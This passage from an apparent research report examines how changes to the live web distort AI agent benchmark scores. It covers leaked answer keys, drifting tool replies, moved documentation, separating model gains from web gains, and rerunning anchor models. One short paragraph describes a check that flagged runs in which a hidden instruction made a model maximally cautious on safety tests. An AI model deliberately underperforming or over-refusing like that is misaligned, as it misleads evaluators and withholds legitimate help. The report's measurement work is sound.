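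For HotpotQA, 333 of the matching pages were on Hugging Face, 157 were on three sites that host research papers, and 92 were on Wikipedia. Some of the Wikipedia matches may not be leaks, because an agent is supposed to find the article a question was based on. Blocking Wikipedia would remove legitimate evidence along with the leaks. Blocking sites is a worse problem for a task like PostTrainBench, where an agent needs public datasets.

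Limiting agents to trusted sources may not prevent leaks either. Valyu, which appears to search curated sources such as the medical library PubMed, retrieved no MedQA answers. But on PubMedQA, a test whose questions come from PubMed articles, its leakage rate was 78%.

### Replies that change without failing

Unlike leaks, which affect particular questions, ordinary changes to web content can affect almost any task that reads live data. In the *DynamicMCPBench* replay described earlier, a program resent, without using a model, the requests from 246 trajectories (the sequences of tool calls with which agents had completed tasks). Only 33% of the replies matched the recordings. An earlier measurement on three families of servers had found a 36% match.

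These are the rates for the main subjects.

| Subject | Completed calls | Identical replies |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tools | 29 | 90% |
| Finance and markets | 74 | 58% |
| AI and agent tools | 115 | 36% |
| Industry and business | 41 | 29% |
| Reference and general knowledge | 48 | 27% |
| Geography and weather | 30 | 27% |
| Law and compliance | 432 | 26% |
| Government statistics | 61 | 25% |
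| Science and health | 47 | 19% |

Developer tools are stable because their content has version numbers and people rarely rewrite old versions. Searches of scholarly and government sources return ranked lists that change whenever someone adds a document. Only about four calls broke outright, all to geography and weather services.

Some of these rates are based on few calls. The 90% for developer tools comes from only 29, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 96%. Law accounts for 46% of all calls, mostly to one publisher's servers, some of which always returned identical replies while others almost never did. Without law, the overall share of identical replies would be about 38%.

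Some changes are harmless, such as when a search lists the same useful document third instead of first. But *DynamicMCPBench* sometimes requires a particular value to appear in a tool's reply. If that value is an unemployment figure that a government office has since revised, an agent that makes the right call will receive the new figure and fail.

Live retesting therefore favors agents that are good at stable subjects. Suppose two agents each solve 60% of a test that is half developer tasks and half government statistics. The first solves 80% of the developer tasks and 40% of the statistics tasks, and the second does the reverse. Suppose also that each task depends on one reply, and that any change in the reply makes the task impossible. At the rates above, the first agent would score 41% on a later run and the second 28%, a gap of 13 points even though neither agent has changed. Real gaps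 would be smaller because many changes are harmless, but repeating the runs would not remove this bias. *DynamicMCPBench* avoids it by scoring agents on stored replies.

Evaluators who must use the live web can report results by subject instead of as one average. If an older agent's score has fallen on government statistics but held steady on developer tasks, the cause is more likely to be changed data than a changed model.

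### Documents that move

Sometimes the information a task needs is still online but has moved. Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Still Fresh?* using 203 questions that programmers had asked about LangChain, a package for building software on top of language models. They collected the documentation and code of ten related projects as of October 2024 and October 2025. They had already broken the answers into 640 key facts, and a language model judged which documents in each collection supported each fact.

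During that year, LangChain's own project shrank from 11,037 documents to 3,628, yet the 2025 collection still fully supported 202 of the 203 questions. LangChain's share of the supporting documents fell from 50.9% to 24.8%. LangChain's JavaScript version, the competing package LlamaIndex and a collection of examples from OpenAI made up most of the difference. In 2024, for example, 12 documents supported the answer to a question about an error in loading PDF files, and 11 of them were in LangChain. In 2025, 26 documents across six projects supported it, and LlamaIndex had the most.

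An agent that searches by subject could still find this material, but one that goes straight to an address it learned in training would often find nothing. The same change to the web could therefore lower one agent's score without affecting another's.

Kuissi and colleagues tested 14 retrieval systems, programs that rank documents by relevance to a question, on both collections. Twelve of the 14 scored lower in 2025 on a measure that rewards placing varied, relevant documents in the top ten. The average score fell by 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest falls were 0.048 for one of the systems that compare meanings and 0.041 for BM25, an older method that matches keywords.

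The rankings changed less than the scores. Kuissi and colleagues compared the rankings at the two dates using Kendall's tau. This is the number of pairs of systems in the same order at both dates, minus the number in reversed order, divided by the total number of pairs, which is 91 for fourteen systems. Tau equals 1 if the two rankings are identical.

| What the measure rewards | Kendall's tau | Pairs that switched order |
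|---|---|---|
| Finding supporting documents in the top 50 | 0.978 | 1 |
| Placing varied, relevant documents in the top 10 | 0.846 | 7 |
| Covering all the key facts in the top 20 | 0.692 | 14 |

A ranking can therefore remain useful after its scores are no longer comparable. The ranking's stability also depended on Kuissi and colleagues judging again which documents were relevant. If they had kept the 2024 list, a system that found an answer in its new location would have received no credit. Because they updated the list, the changes in score reflect both new grading and new documents.

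These results may not apply to other subjects. Programmers copy and adapt code, so a feature that disappears from one package often survives in another, but if a local council deletes the minutes of a meeting, there may be no other copy. Kuissi and colleagues point out that on Wikipedia the answer to a question may change, not just its location. They also tested retrieval systems rather than agents, and an agent can search again after a poor first result.

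### Blocked requests, dead links and expired questions

There is little evidence on how often live-web tasks become impossible. The 0.4% breakage rate in *DynamicMCPBench* counts only failures with a known cause, such as a changed interface. Another 320 calls failed for reasons the team could not identify. If all of them were permanent failures, the breakage rate would be 26%. Among security services, 69 calls failed and only seven completed. The program retried each failed call only once, which is not enough to distinguish a dead service from a temporary fault. The team suggests spacing retries over several hours to separate the two.

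Sites can also refuse automated visitors, as the school's site did in the example from Zhu and colleagues. Evaluators sometimes cause this themselves. In an early test, *DynamicMCPBench* lost nine of ten Wikipedia trajectories because its program sent too many requests at once and Wikipedia limited them. It then restricted the program to one request at a time per server. An evaluator who ran agents one by one in the first year and fifty at a time in the second could see a similar drop and mistake it for a change in the web. Evaluators should therefore keep the number of simultaneous runs the same and record it in the log.

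A question expires when its stored answer stops being true. A product recommendation in *EverydayBench*, for example, can become wrong when the price changes. Dammu notes that WebQuestions and several other widely used tests took their answers from Freebase, a public database of facts that closed in 2015, so their answer keys no longer match current knowledge. A model answering from old training data may still match an outdated key. An agent that searches the live web may lose the point for a correct, up-to-date answer, so a better search tool could lower its score.

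### Signs of each change in the logs

The table lists the usual effect of each change on an unchanged agent and the sign to look for in its transcripts. Checking for most of these signs requires the full text of the search results and pages from both dates, along with any error messages.

| Change to the web | Usual direction | Sign in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Someone posts a copy of the test with its answers | Up | A retrieved page contains the question almost word for word, and the agent adopts the answer on that page |
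| A paper or another agent's transcript quotes test items | Up | Search results mention the test by name, and the matching text is in a paper or a record of an earlier run |
| A host removes a leaked copy | Down | An address that supplied an answer in the first run is missing from the second, and accuracy falls mainly on those questions |
| New software, data or methods appear | Up | The agent installs, downloads or reads something newer than the first run |
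| A page or tool returns different content | Either | The request succeeds, but the text differs and the agent's next steps diverge |
| Documents move to another site | Down, or no change | The first address fails or lacks the material, and the agent finds the same passage elsewhere after more searches |
| The correct answer changes | Down | Several agents give the same "wrong" answer and cite current pages for it |
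| A page or service closes | Down | The same request fails for every agent, including on retries many hours apart |
| A site blocks or limits automated visitors | Down | The site returns refusals or human-verification pages, or failures increase with the number of simultaneous runs |
| A tool's interface changes | Down | Calls that once worked return errors about missing or unknown fields |

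## Separating better models from a better web

An evaluator can tell from logs that the web changed between two runs, but not how many points the change added or removed. Published scores rarely show this either. Most leaderboards list one result for each model, from a run close to the model's release, so newer models were also tested on a newer web.

### Why one score per model is not enough

Suppose a score depends on the model's release date r and the web date w, both in years, in the simplest possible way:

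Y = c + a·r + b·w.

Here c is a constant, a is the yearly gain from better models and b is the yearly gain from a better web. If every model runs on the day of its release, r equals w and the equation becomes

Y = c + (a + b)·r.

A regression can then estimate only the sum a + b. If scores rise by 12 points a year, a = 12 and b = 0 fit the data as well as a = 8 and b = 4, or a = 15 and b = −3. A negative b would mean that the web is making the tasks harder and hiding some of the models' progress. Adding more models does not help, and neither does waiting a month before each test, because the two dates still rise together. Testing some models much longer after release than others would help, but if the delays differ by only a few weeks, the separate estimates of a and b will be very imprecise.

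Demographers have the same problem when they try to tell whether a change in, say, people's vocabulary comes from their age, the year of the survey (the period) or the year of their birth (the cohort). Age equals period minus cohort, so nobody can vary one while holding the other two fixed. *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* (Fosse and Winship, 2019) traces such analyses back to the 1860s and finds little agreement on how to do them, despite hundreds of articles on the subject.

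*Age Period Cohort analysis* (Bell, 2020) illustrates the problem with two imaginary worlds. In one, a measure of health rises by one unit with each year of age, each calendar year and each later year of birth. In the other, it rises by two units with each calendar year, while age and birth year have no effect. Because age plus birth year equals calendar year, the two worlds produce identical data.

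For an AI model, the release date corresponds to the birth year, the web date to the survey year, and the time since release to age. A leaderboard of release-day scores is like a survey that measures each generation once, always at the same age. Demographers usually have data on people of many ages. Fosse and Winship explain that such data let them identify curves and sudden jumps in the effects of age, birth year and survey year, and only the straight-line trends remain inseparable. Release-day scores cover a single age, so the curves and jumps are inseparable too. For example, a sudden rise in these scores could come from a new training method or from a leaked answer key.

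Bell remarks that only an ageing technology or a time machine could break the link for people. Evaluators can do something close to time travel with AI models by running an old model on today's web or giving a new one stored pages from before its release.

An old model ages in one respect, because its knowledge goes out of date. Running the model again measures this effect together with the other effects of the changed web, and they don't need to be separated because score drift includes both. In demographers' terms, following one cohort through time measures the sum of age and period effects, which for an unchanged model is the drift.

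The equation above also assumes that a better web adds the same number of points to every model's score. *The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations* (2019) criticizes the same assumption in demography, arguing that it is a conceptual error to treat the effects of age, period and cohort as independent and additive. In an example from Bell, a war raises death rates mainly among young men, so the effect of the year depends on a person's age. Similarly, a new dataset may help only the models that can use it. To check for this, an evaluator has to run both models on both webs.

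### Two models on two webs

The scores in this example are invented.

| | Old web | New web |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 36% |
| New model | 45% | 57% |

A leaderboard would show the old model's 30% and the new model's 57%, a gain of 27 points. All four scores together give five other figures:

- The model effect on the old web is 45 − 30 = 15 points.
- The model effect on the new web is 57 − 36 = 21 points.
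- The web effect for the old model is 36 − 30 = 6 points.
- The web effect for the new model is 57 − 45 = 12 points.
- The interaction is 57 − 45 − 36 + 30 = 6 points.

The interaction is the part of the gain that appears only when the better model and the better web are combined. Replacing the model alone adds 15 points and replacing the web alone adds 6, for a total of 21. Replacing both adds 27, so the interaction is 6 points.

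There are two ways to divide all 27 points between the model and the web. If the web changes first, it gets 6 points and the model gets 21. If the model changes first, it gets 15 and the web gets 12. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (Naszodi, 2021) sets out both formulas and shows that each gives the whole interaction to whichever factor changes second. Naszodi compares this to crediting the pleasure of instant coffee to either the powder or the water, depending on which went into the cup last, when neither makes a drink alone. She prefers to report the interaction separately, which here gives 15 points to the model, 6 to the web and 6 to the interaction.

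Another common solution is to average over both orders, which attributes (15 + 21)/2 = 18 points to the model and (6 + 12)/2 = 9 to the web. With two factors, this average is the same as the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among those who produced it. The two parts add up to 27, and nobody has to choose an order. But weighting both orders equally gives each factor half of the interaction, and nothing in the four scores supports an even split. The averages also don't describe any actual comparison, since neither model gained 9 points from the new web.

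Averages are most misleading when the effects they combine have opposite signs. If the new web lowered the old model's score by 4 points and raised the new model's by 8, the average web effect would be +2, which is wrong for both. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, found reversals of this kind in hospital records. Among intensive-care patients with moderately raised heart rates, the death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. The patients' condition on admission added 2.1 points to this gap when women were the reference group and reduced it by 0.7 points when men were, although the second figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Quintero and colleagues advise researchers always to report both directions, which evaluators of agents can do by publishing all four scores.

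### The size and direction of the interaction

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) tested programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true. They ran three programs from 1996–2003 and three from 2016–2019 on a computer from 1999 and another from 2019, giving each program 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. About half of the total gain was interaction, the extra gain from changing both programs and computer, beyond the sum of the gains from changing each alone. The table gives the average number of problems solved, calculated from the paper's results.

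| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Older programs | 53 | 80 |
| Newer programs | 94 | 191 |

The newer computer alone added 27 solved problems and the newer programs alone added 41, but together they added 138, so the interaction between them accounted for the other 70. Fichte and colleagues compared the older programs on the new computer with the newer programs on the old one, and concluded that better algorithms mattered at least as much as better hardware. That comparison leaves out the interaction, which was larger than either separate gain.

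The individual results also show the risk of judging an environment by one old system. Grasp, the oldest program, solved 73 problems on the 1999 computer and only 76 on the 2019 one, while MapleSat19 went from 77 to 195. Anyone who tested only Grasp would have concluded that twenty years of hardware progress was worth almost nothing. Testing only an old model could similarly underestimate the value of a better web.

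The interaction can also be negative. In *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), where agents look for the earlier papers that inspired new research, search improved weak models' results more than strong models' results. Similarly, in Xian and colleagues' experiment with dated searches, the date limit mattered less for stronger models. If a year of new web material has the same effect, the older model will gain more from it than the newer one. The opposite seems more likely for tasks such as PostTrainBench, where using a new method takes skill.

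Whether there is an interaction can depend on how change is measured. If the new model in the invented example had risen from 45% to 54%, the interaction would be 3 percentage points. But both models' scores would have risen by a fifth, so there would be no interaction in proportional terms. Evaluators should therefore state whether they measure change in percentage points or as a proportion of the starting score.

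Interactions are also hard to measure precisely. The formula combines four scores, so if their errors are independent and equally large, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of a single score. Claude Opus 4.5's scores on PostTrainBench had a standard deviation of 4.5 points between rounds. If both models varied that much, three rounds per score would give the interaction a standard error of about 5.2 points, and a true interaction of 6 points could easily be missed. Nine rounds would reduce the standard error to 3 points. The model effect averaged over both webs is easier to estimate, because its standard error is the same as that of a single score.

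### Which figure to report

Most evaluators will not have all four scores. If they rerun the old model today as an anchor, they get the 36% in the example. The new model's 57% is 21 points higher, which is the model effect on today's web. If they instead run the new model on a snapshot from the time of the first test, they get the 45%. This is 15 points above the old model's 30%, which is the model effect on the web as it was then. Both figures are correct. A snapshot made today would also give 21 points if both models ran on it and it reproduced today's web faithfully.

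An anchor cannot replace a snapshot of the old web. The old model's score drifted by 6 points, and subtracting that drift from the new model's 57% gives 51%, but the new model's real score on the old web is 45%. The difference between 51% and 45% is the interaction, which the subtraction assumes is zero. Evaluators who expect to need both figures have to store the web and choose a model that will still be available later, before the first test ends.

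The right figure depends on the decision.

| Decision | Figure needed | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between the two models for use now | Model effect on the new web | 21 points |
| Judge how much models have improved under the original test conditions | Model effect on the old web | 15 points |
| Forecast the release-day scores of future models | Total gain | 27 points |
| Judge what a deployed system can do today | That system's score on the new web | 57% for the new model, 36% for the old one |
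| Update an old assessment of a model still in use | Web effect for that model | 6 points |

A comparison of models needs to test both on the same web. The choice between 15 and 21 matters less if the evaluator only wants to know which model is better, provided that the models rank in the same order on both webs. The relevant figure is 21 if the evaluator wants to know whether the improvement justifies a higher price, because a buyer will use the model on the current web.

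Forecasters who expect both models and the web to keep improving as before can extend the release-day trend without separating the two effects. Fosse and Winship note that straight-line extrapolations avoid the identification problem, because every way of dividing the trend predicts the same future values. Forecasters need separate effects when they expect the models or the web to change course. For instance, if new models stopped appearing but the web kept improving, the 27-point trend would be far too high, and the forecaster would need the web effect for the latest model, which is 12 points in the example.

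Someone judging a deployed system needs its current score, whatever the causes. The old model now scores 36%, so last year's 30% understates what its users can do with it. Removing the web's contribution would make the judgment worse. An evaluator who tests for a dangerous ability on a frozen copy of the web could miss an increase that has already happened.

### TimeWarp, a real crossed design

*TimeWarp* runs several models on several versions of the same websites, so it can directly measure interactions between model and site version. It has an encyclopedia like Wikipedia, a news site like the BBC's, and a shop with about 1.18 million products taken from Amazon. Each site has six versions. Versions 1 to 5 imitate successive periods of web design, and version 6 has a minimal interface. Each of the 231 goals, such as ordering a particular product or counting the articles about a person, is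 repeated on all six versions, for a total of 1,386 tasks.

The goals and the sites' content stay the same across versions, but the way to reach the content changes. In the oldest version of the encyclopedia, the search box is at the bottom of the page and finds only exact matches. The version 5 news site hides its search box behind an icon, and the version 5 shop shows pop-up advertisements.

The table shows success rates, in percent, for two models without extra training. Each model received the pages either as a text outline or as a screenshot with labels on the parts it could click.

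| Model and input | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, text | 20.7 | 22.0 | 24.6 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 23.9 |
| Gemma-3 12B, text | 19.7 | 15.2 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 15.8 | 21.7 |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, labeled screenshot | 2.6 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.4 | 14.2 | 21.0 |
| Gemma-3 12B, labeled screenshot | 7.4 | 9.1 | 10.3 | 14.8 | 9.7 | 14.5 |

With screenshots, Gemma leads on the three oldest versions and Qwen on the three newest. Between versions 2 and 4, Qwen gains 16.9 points and Gemma 5.7, a difference of 11.2 points. Averaged over these two versions, Qwen would lead by one point, although it trails by 4.6 on version 2 and leads by 6.6 on version 4. With text, Qwen leads on all six versions, and the two models' gains between versions 2 and 4 differ by only 1.9 points. Each figure is an average of three runs on 103 test goals, so chance could explain differences of a few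 points.

The input format is part of the scaffold, so these results also show that an interaction measured with one scaffold may not hold for another. An evaluator who changes the model, the web and the scaffold needs eight scores to separate all their effects. *WebPageBench* (2026) tests 24 pairings of model and scaffold on 152 tasks and lets evaluators hold the model, the scaffold or the interface fixed when comparing scores.

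The largest interaction in *TimeWarp* comes from training. *TimeWarp* trained copies of a small model, Qwen-3 4B, to imitate a stronger agent's successful runs on particular versions of the sites. A copy trained on version 1 scored 23.0% on version 1 and 9.7% on version 5, while a copy trained on version 5 scored 13.6% on version 1 and 20.1% on version 5.

If the copy trained on version 1 were last year's model and the copy trained on version 5 were this year's, and each were tested once on the web of its time, a leaderboard would show a fall from 23.0% to 20.1%. Yet the newer model scores 10.4 points higher than the older one on the new sites and 9.4 points lower on the old ones. Averaged over both sets of sites, the newer model is only 0.5 points better, while the interaction between model and web version is 19.8 points. Each model does better than the other on the web it was trained on,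 which is visible only when both are tested on both versions. Training on versions 1 to 5 together removed most of this dependence, and the resulting copy scored between 29.7% and 31.7% on every version, including version 6, which it had not seen.

*TimeWarp* does not measure most of the drift that affects agents on the live web. Its sites gain no new datasets, software or papers, no answers leak, and no facts change. The old versions are reconstructions based on archived pages, and the three sites leave out social media, government services and much else. The models are small, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and anyone can download them. They do not include separate old and new generations. The results show that interactions can be large enough to reverse a ranking, but they do not give a yearly rate of drift.

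In the documentation study by Kuissi and colleagues, the content changed between 2024 and 2025. On the study's top-ten measure, Qwen3 8B, which compares meanings, scored 0.503 on the 2024 collection, and the keyword method BM25 scored 0.228, a difference of 0.275. On the 2025 collection, they scored 0.480 and 0.187, so Qwen3's lead grew by only 0.018, to 0.293. Comparing BM25's 2024 score with Qwen3's 2025 score would give a gain of 0.252, smaller than the lead on either collection, because the newer documents made the task harder for both.

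Huang and colleagues made fresh runs of three agents on the live web 30 days apart. The agents ranked in the same order by average score both times, and 87% of the pairwise orderings on individual tasks stayed the same. Some of the other 13% probably changed by chance. This suggests that changes to the web over that month affected the three agents similarly, but a month allows little time for new tools and data to appear.

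## Measuring drift by re-running old models

An evaluator can measure drift by re-running an old agent on the same tasks. The agent's unchanged model is the anchor model. Before treating a change in the agent's score as drift, the evaluator needs to know that the model, scaffold and grader are the same as in the first run, and that chance would rarely produce so large a change.

The procedure has six steps:

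1. Choose several anchor models that should still be available at later dates.
2. Store the agents, the tasks, the grader and a full record of the first runs.
3. Run each anchor several times on the first date to learn how much its score varies by chance.
4. Run the anchors again on a fixed schedule, and whenever a new model takes the test.
5. Compare the two dates task by task.
6. Read the transcripts of the tasks whose results changed.

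### Choosing anchor models

Open-weight models make the safest anchors because an evaluator can keep a copy, while a provider can change or withdraw a hosted model at any time. Renting an open-weight model from a provider brings back some of this risk. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that providers can save money by serving a smaller or compressed version, and proposes a statistical test to detect such swaps. It is safer to run the stored copy on one's own machines, with the same version of the serving software each time. The strongest models are usually hosted, though, so a good set of anchors also includes one or two of those for as long as they are available.

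Anchors should score well away from 0% and 100%. Item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty on one scale, shows why. In a common version, the probability that a model passes a task is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates weaker models from stronger ones. Suppose that a is 1 and that a better web lowers a task's difficulty by 0.5. A model that had a 50% chance of passing now has a 62% chance. A model that had a 5% chance rises only to 8%, and one that had a 95% chance only to 97%. An anchor near either end of the scale would barely register the change.

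Three or four anchors with initial scores between about 25% and 75% would show whether drift depends on ability. They should come from several developers, because one company's agents often share a search tool. If the company changes that tool, the scores of all its anchors could shift together, and the evaluator could mistake this for a change in the web.

### Storing the first run

The later run has to repeat the first one exactly, so the evaluator should store the scaffold's code and prompts, the installed packages, the tasks, the answer key, the grader and the limits on time and tokens. The records that Huang and colleagues published for *EverydayBench* show that Claude Code moved from version 2.1.305 to 2.1.311 while they were testing Claude Fable 5.1. They also ran one agent on 25 tasks, and it averaged 79.0% with a limit of 3,000 seconds and 73.5% with a limit of 900, so using the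 wrong limit in the later run could introduce an error as large as the drift itself.

Huang and colleagues discarded any attempt that a timeout or software error interrupted, then retried until one finished. This is reasonable when comparing agents on one date, but in a drift study it could hide part of the drift, because slow or dead websites may cause more timeouts at the later date. Evaluators should report the number of discarded attempts at both dates.

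Some of the agent's tools may disappear before the rerun. In *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026) had to replace a paid search service for US company filings with the regulator's free search. They sent 53 stored queries to both services, and in all 81 cases they checked, both returned the target company's main filings. An evaluator who learns that a tool will close can make the same comparison while both tools still work. If the results differ, the replacement has changed the scaffold, and the difference between the two scores no longer measures drift alone.

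### Checking that a hosted anchor is unchanged

Scores on live-web tasks cannot show whether a hosted model has changed, because drift also affects those scores. Testing for such a change requires questions that the model answers without tools. The probes by Chauvin and colleagues, described earlier, can detect very small changes, but the more sensitive ones require access to the model's token probabilities.

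Item response theory offers a check that needs only the model's answers. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted the formula above to the answers of up to 192 language models on eight safety tests, which cover behaviors such as refusing harmful requests and answering truthfully. To check a model, they re-estimated its ability from 40 questions and compared the result with a stored estimate. The check raised an alarm if the gap was larger than the smallest difference that 40 questions can reliably detect. It flagged 84% of runs in which a hidden instruction told the model to be as cautious as possible on every question. It could also tell apart 99.5% of 8,911 pairs of different models on at least one of the eight tests.

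Two models with the same ability can still give different answers. In the 41 pairs that the ability check could not separate, the two models differed on a median of 1,052 questions, so Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also compared individual answers. They collected new answers to 500 questions from 16 hosted services and matched each service to the model whose stored answers best matched its own. This correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. The remaining two services appeared to run the same model, and the method correctly did not separate them.

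A hosted model does not repeat its answers exactly, so the evaluator must first measure how often they vary. These experiments also involved fairly large differences. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier research that found software-only checks unreliable against subtle substitutions. A passed check is therefore good evidence that the model behaves much as before, but it does not prove the provider has changed nothing. If an anchor fails the check, the evaluator should leave it out of the drift estimate from that date on.

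### Learning how much scores vary by chance

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. They used two scaffolds and two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times. Within each combination, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Runs usually diverged within the first few percent of their text, and these small early differences led to different solutions.

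Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely word, did not remove the variation. Scores for one model, DeepSWE-preview, still ranged from 18.2% to 21.4% in one scaffold. The setting also made it a much weaker agent, lowering its average score from 31.4% to 20.4%. An evaluator should instead keep the anchor's normal temperature and repeat the runs.

The number of repeats needed depends on how small a drift the evaluator wants to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports from the same study that detecting a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs and a 1-point gain about 36, since halving the effect quadruples the number of runs needed.

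Agents' scores can vary more on smaller tests. Galeone and colleagues ran a finance agent seven times without changing it. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4.5, web search and company filings to answer 18 questions, and its answers met between 105 and 123 of the 149 grading criteria, depending on the run. The standard deviation of its score works out at 4.3 percentage points, so the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 6 points. If this agent were run once at each date, a 6-point change in its score would not be unusual.

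Between consecutive runs, 15 to 28 criteria changed from pass to fail or back. If those changes were independent, the total number passed would typically have changed by four or five. It changed by about ten, probably because criteria for the same question tend to change together. Evaluators should calculate uncertainty by question rather than by criterion, because 149 criteria on 18 questions provide much less information than 149 separate tasks.

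Repeated runs also show which tasks are unstable. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one model five times on 32 test cases. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16. If the model starts failing one of those 15 a year later, that deserves more attention than another change among the 16.

Research tasks may need extra repeats. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports four runs of Claude Opus 4.6 on several machine-learning problems. Gains from ordinary engineering, such as using a stronger base model, varied little between runs. On one problem, though, a large gain depended on an unusual reformulation of the training objective, which the agent found in only two of the four runs. If an anchor found it by chance on one date but not the other, its score would appear to have drifted.

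Runs on a single day share search results and website failures, so they miss ordinary day-to-day variation. A second batch a week later would show how large that variation is, before new tools and papers have had much time to appear.

### A worked example

Suppose an anchor attempts 200 tasks once in March 2026 and once in March 2027. It passes 80 the first time and 92 the second. Thirty tasks flip from fail to pass, 18 flip from pass to fail, and the other 152 give the same result.

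Give each task a difference of +1, 0 or −1. The average difference is (30 − 18)/200 = 0.06, so the estimated drift is +6 points. The variance of the differences is 48/200 − 0.06² = 0.2364, and the standard error of the average is

√(0.2364/200) ≈ 0.034, or 3.4 points.

The 95% interval is 6 ± 1.96 × 3.4, or about −0.7 to 12.7 points, so the result is consistent with no drift and with a gain of 12 points. If flips in both directions were equally likely, 48 flips would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 18 about 11% of the time.

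Comparing task by task makes the estimate more precise. If the evaluator had kept only the two totals, 40% and 46%, and treated them as scores on unrelated sets of tasks, the standard error would have been 4.9 points.

Some of the remaining uncertainty comes from chance within each run, and some from the choice of tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these prediction noise and data noise. Averaging repeated runs reduces prediction noise. It doesn't reduce data noise, because a different set of tasks might have drifted by a different amount.

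Which kinds of noise matter depends on the question. An evaluator correcting a leaderboard that always uses these 200 tasks only needs to know how far the score on them moved, so the tasks are fixed and only prediction noise counts. An evaluator estimating how much the web has helped with research tasks in general has to treat the 200 as a sample, so noise from the choice of tasks counts too. Wang argues that most evaluations need the second approach, because people usually care more about the ability behind a score than about the particular questions.

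Repeated runs make it possible to separate the two. Suppose the evaluator ran the anchor twice in March 2026 and the results disagreed on 40 of the 200 tasks. If p is the chance of passing a task, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is also the variance of the difference between them. Chance within runs therefore accounts for about 40/200 = 0.20 of the variance of 0.2364. The other 0.0364 reflects real differences in drift between tasks. With n tasks and K runs at each date, the standard errors are

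- √(0.20/(nK)) if the tasks are fixed
- √((0.0364 + 0.20/K)/n) if the tasks are a sample.

The table keeps the estimated drift at +6 points and assumes that runs vary equally at both dates.

| Tasks | Runs at each date | Standard error, fixed tasks | 95% interval, fixed tasks | Standard error, sampled tasks | 95% interval, sampled tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 3.2 | −0.2 to 12.2 | 3.4 | −0.7 to 12.7 |
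| 200 | 5 | 1.4 | 3.2 to 8.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 to 9.8 |
| 200 | 10 | 1.0 | 4.0 to 8.0 | 1.7 | 2.7 to 9.3 |
| 800 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.9 to 9.1 | 1.7 | 2.6 to 9.4 |
| 800 | 5 | 0.7 | 4.6 to 7.4 | 1.0 | 4.1 to 7.9 |

For sampled tasks, running 800 tasks once gives almost the same precision as running 200 tasks ten times, with less than half as many runs. Repeats still help when an evaluator cannot write more tasks. Wang found that prediction noise, the variation between repeated answers to the same question, is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval's 164 programming questions, the smallest difference that a typical comparison of two models can detect is about 11 points if it ignores which questions each model got right. Comparing the models question by question and averaging repeated answers lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

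The formulas assume that tasks flip independently. If ten tasks depend on one website and it closes, all ten may fail together. The evaluator should then treat those ten as a single group when calculating the standard error.

### Reading the tasks that flipped

In the example, 48 tasks flipped between pass and fail over the year, but 40 flipped between two runs in the same month. The evaluator would therefore learn nothing about changes to the web from most of the 48 transcripts. With five runs at each date, the evaluator can start with tasks that the anchor failed every time in 2026 and passed every time in 2027, or the reverse. Tasks that flipped to pass need as much scrutiny as those that flipped to fail, because a leaked answer raises the score.

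An explanation of a failure based on one transcript can be convincing but wrong. Galeone and colleagues had a language model diagnose 20 failed runs of their finance agent, then had four others read the same transcripts independently. The first model identified the same fault as another model in 94% of comparisons, but placed the decisive step within five events of the other's choice in only 56%. In one case, its diagnosis was that correcting a single decision would have fixed every later calculation. But in another run of the same question, the agent made that decision correctly and still failed all eight checks.

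The evaluator can test an explanation by repeating the task with the stored 2026 version of the suspect page instead of the current one. If the anchor goes back to its old result in several runs, the change to that page probably caused the flip.

### Rerunning fewer tasks

Full reruns can be expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) puts the typical cost of running one agent once through a group of standard benchmarks at about $800. At that price, running three anchors five times on each of four dates would cost about $48,000.

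Ndzomga used results from eight agent benchmarks to test whether fewer tasks would be enough. The best method kept only tasks that 30–70% of earlier attempts had passed. On the seven benchmarks with enough tasks in that range, it removed 44–70% of the tasks, and the rankings of agents stayed close to those from the full tests. But when the scaffold was new, the share of variation in agents' actual scores that the best subsets could predict fell from 90% to 65%.

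This is a serious limitation for measuring drift, because drift is a change in scores, not rankings. The method also leaves out some of the tasks most likely to reveal drift. If no agent could pass a task in 2026, the subset would exclude it, even though every agent might pass it in 2027 after someone published the missing tool. The subset would also exclude an easy task that later became impossible because a website closed. Ndzomga recommends keeping full runs for checking drift.

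A random subset avoids this bias but is less precise. In the worked example, rerunning a random quarter of the tasks once would double the standard error to 6.9 points. A compromise is to rerun all the mid-range tasks and a random sample of the others, then weight the results by each group's share of the full test. For example, if the score drift is +10 points on 80 mid-range tasks and +2 points on a sample of the other 120, the estimated drift for the full test is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2 points.

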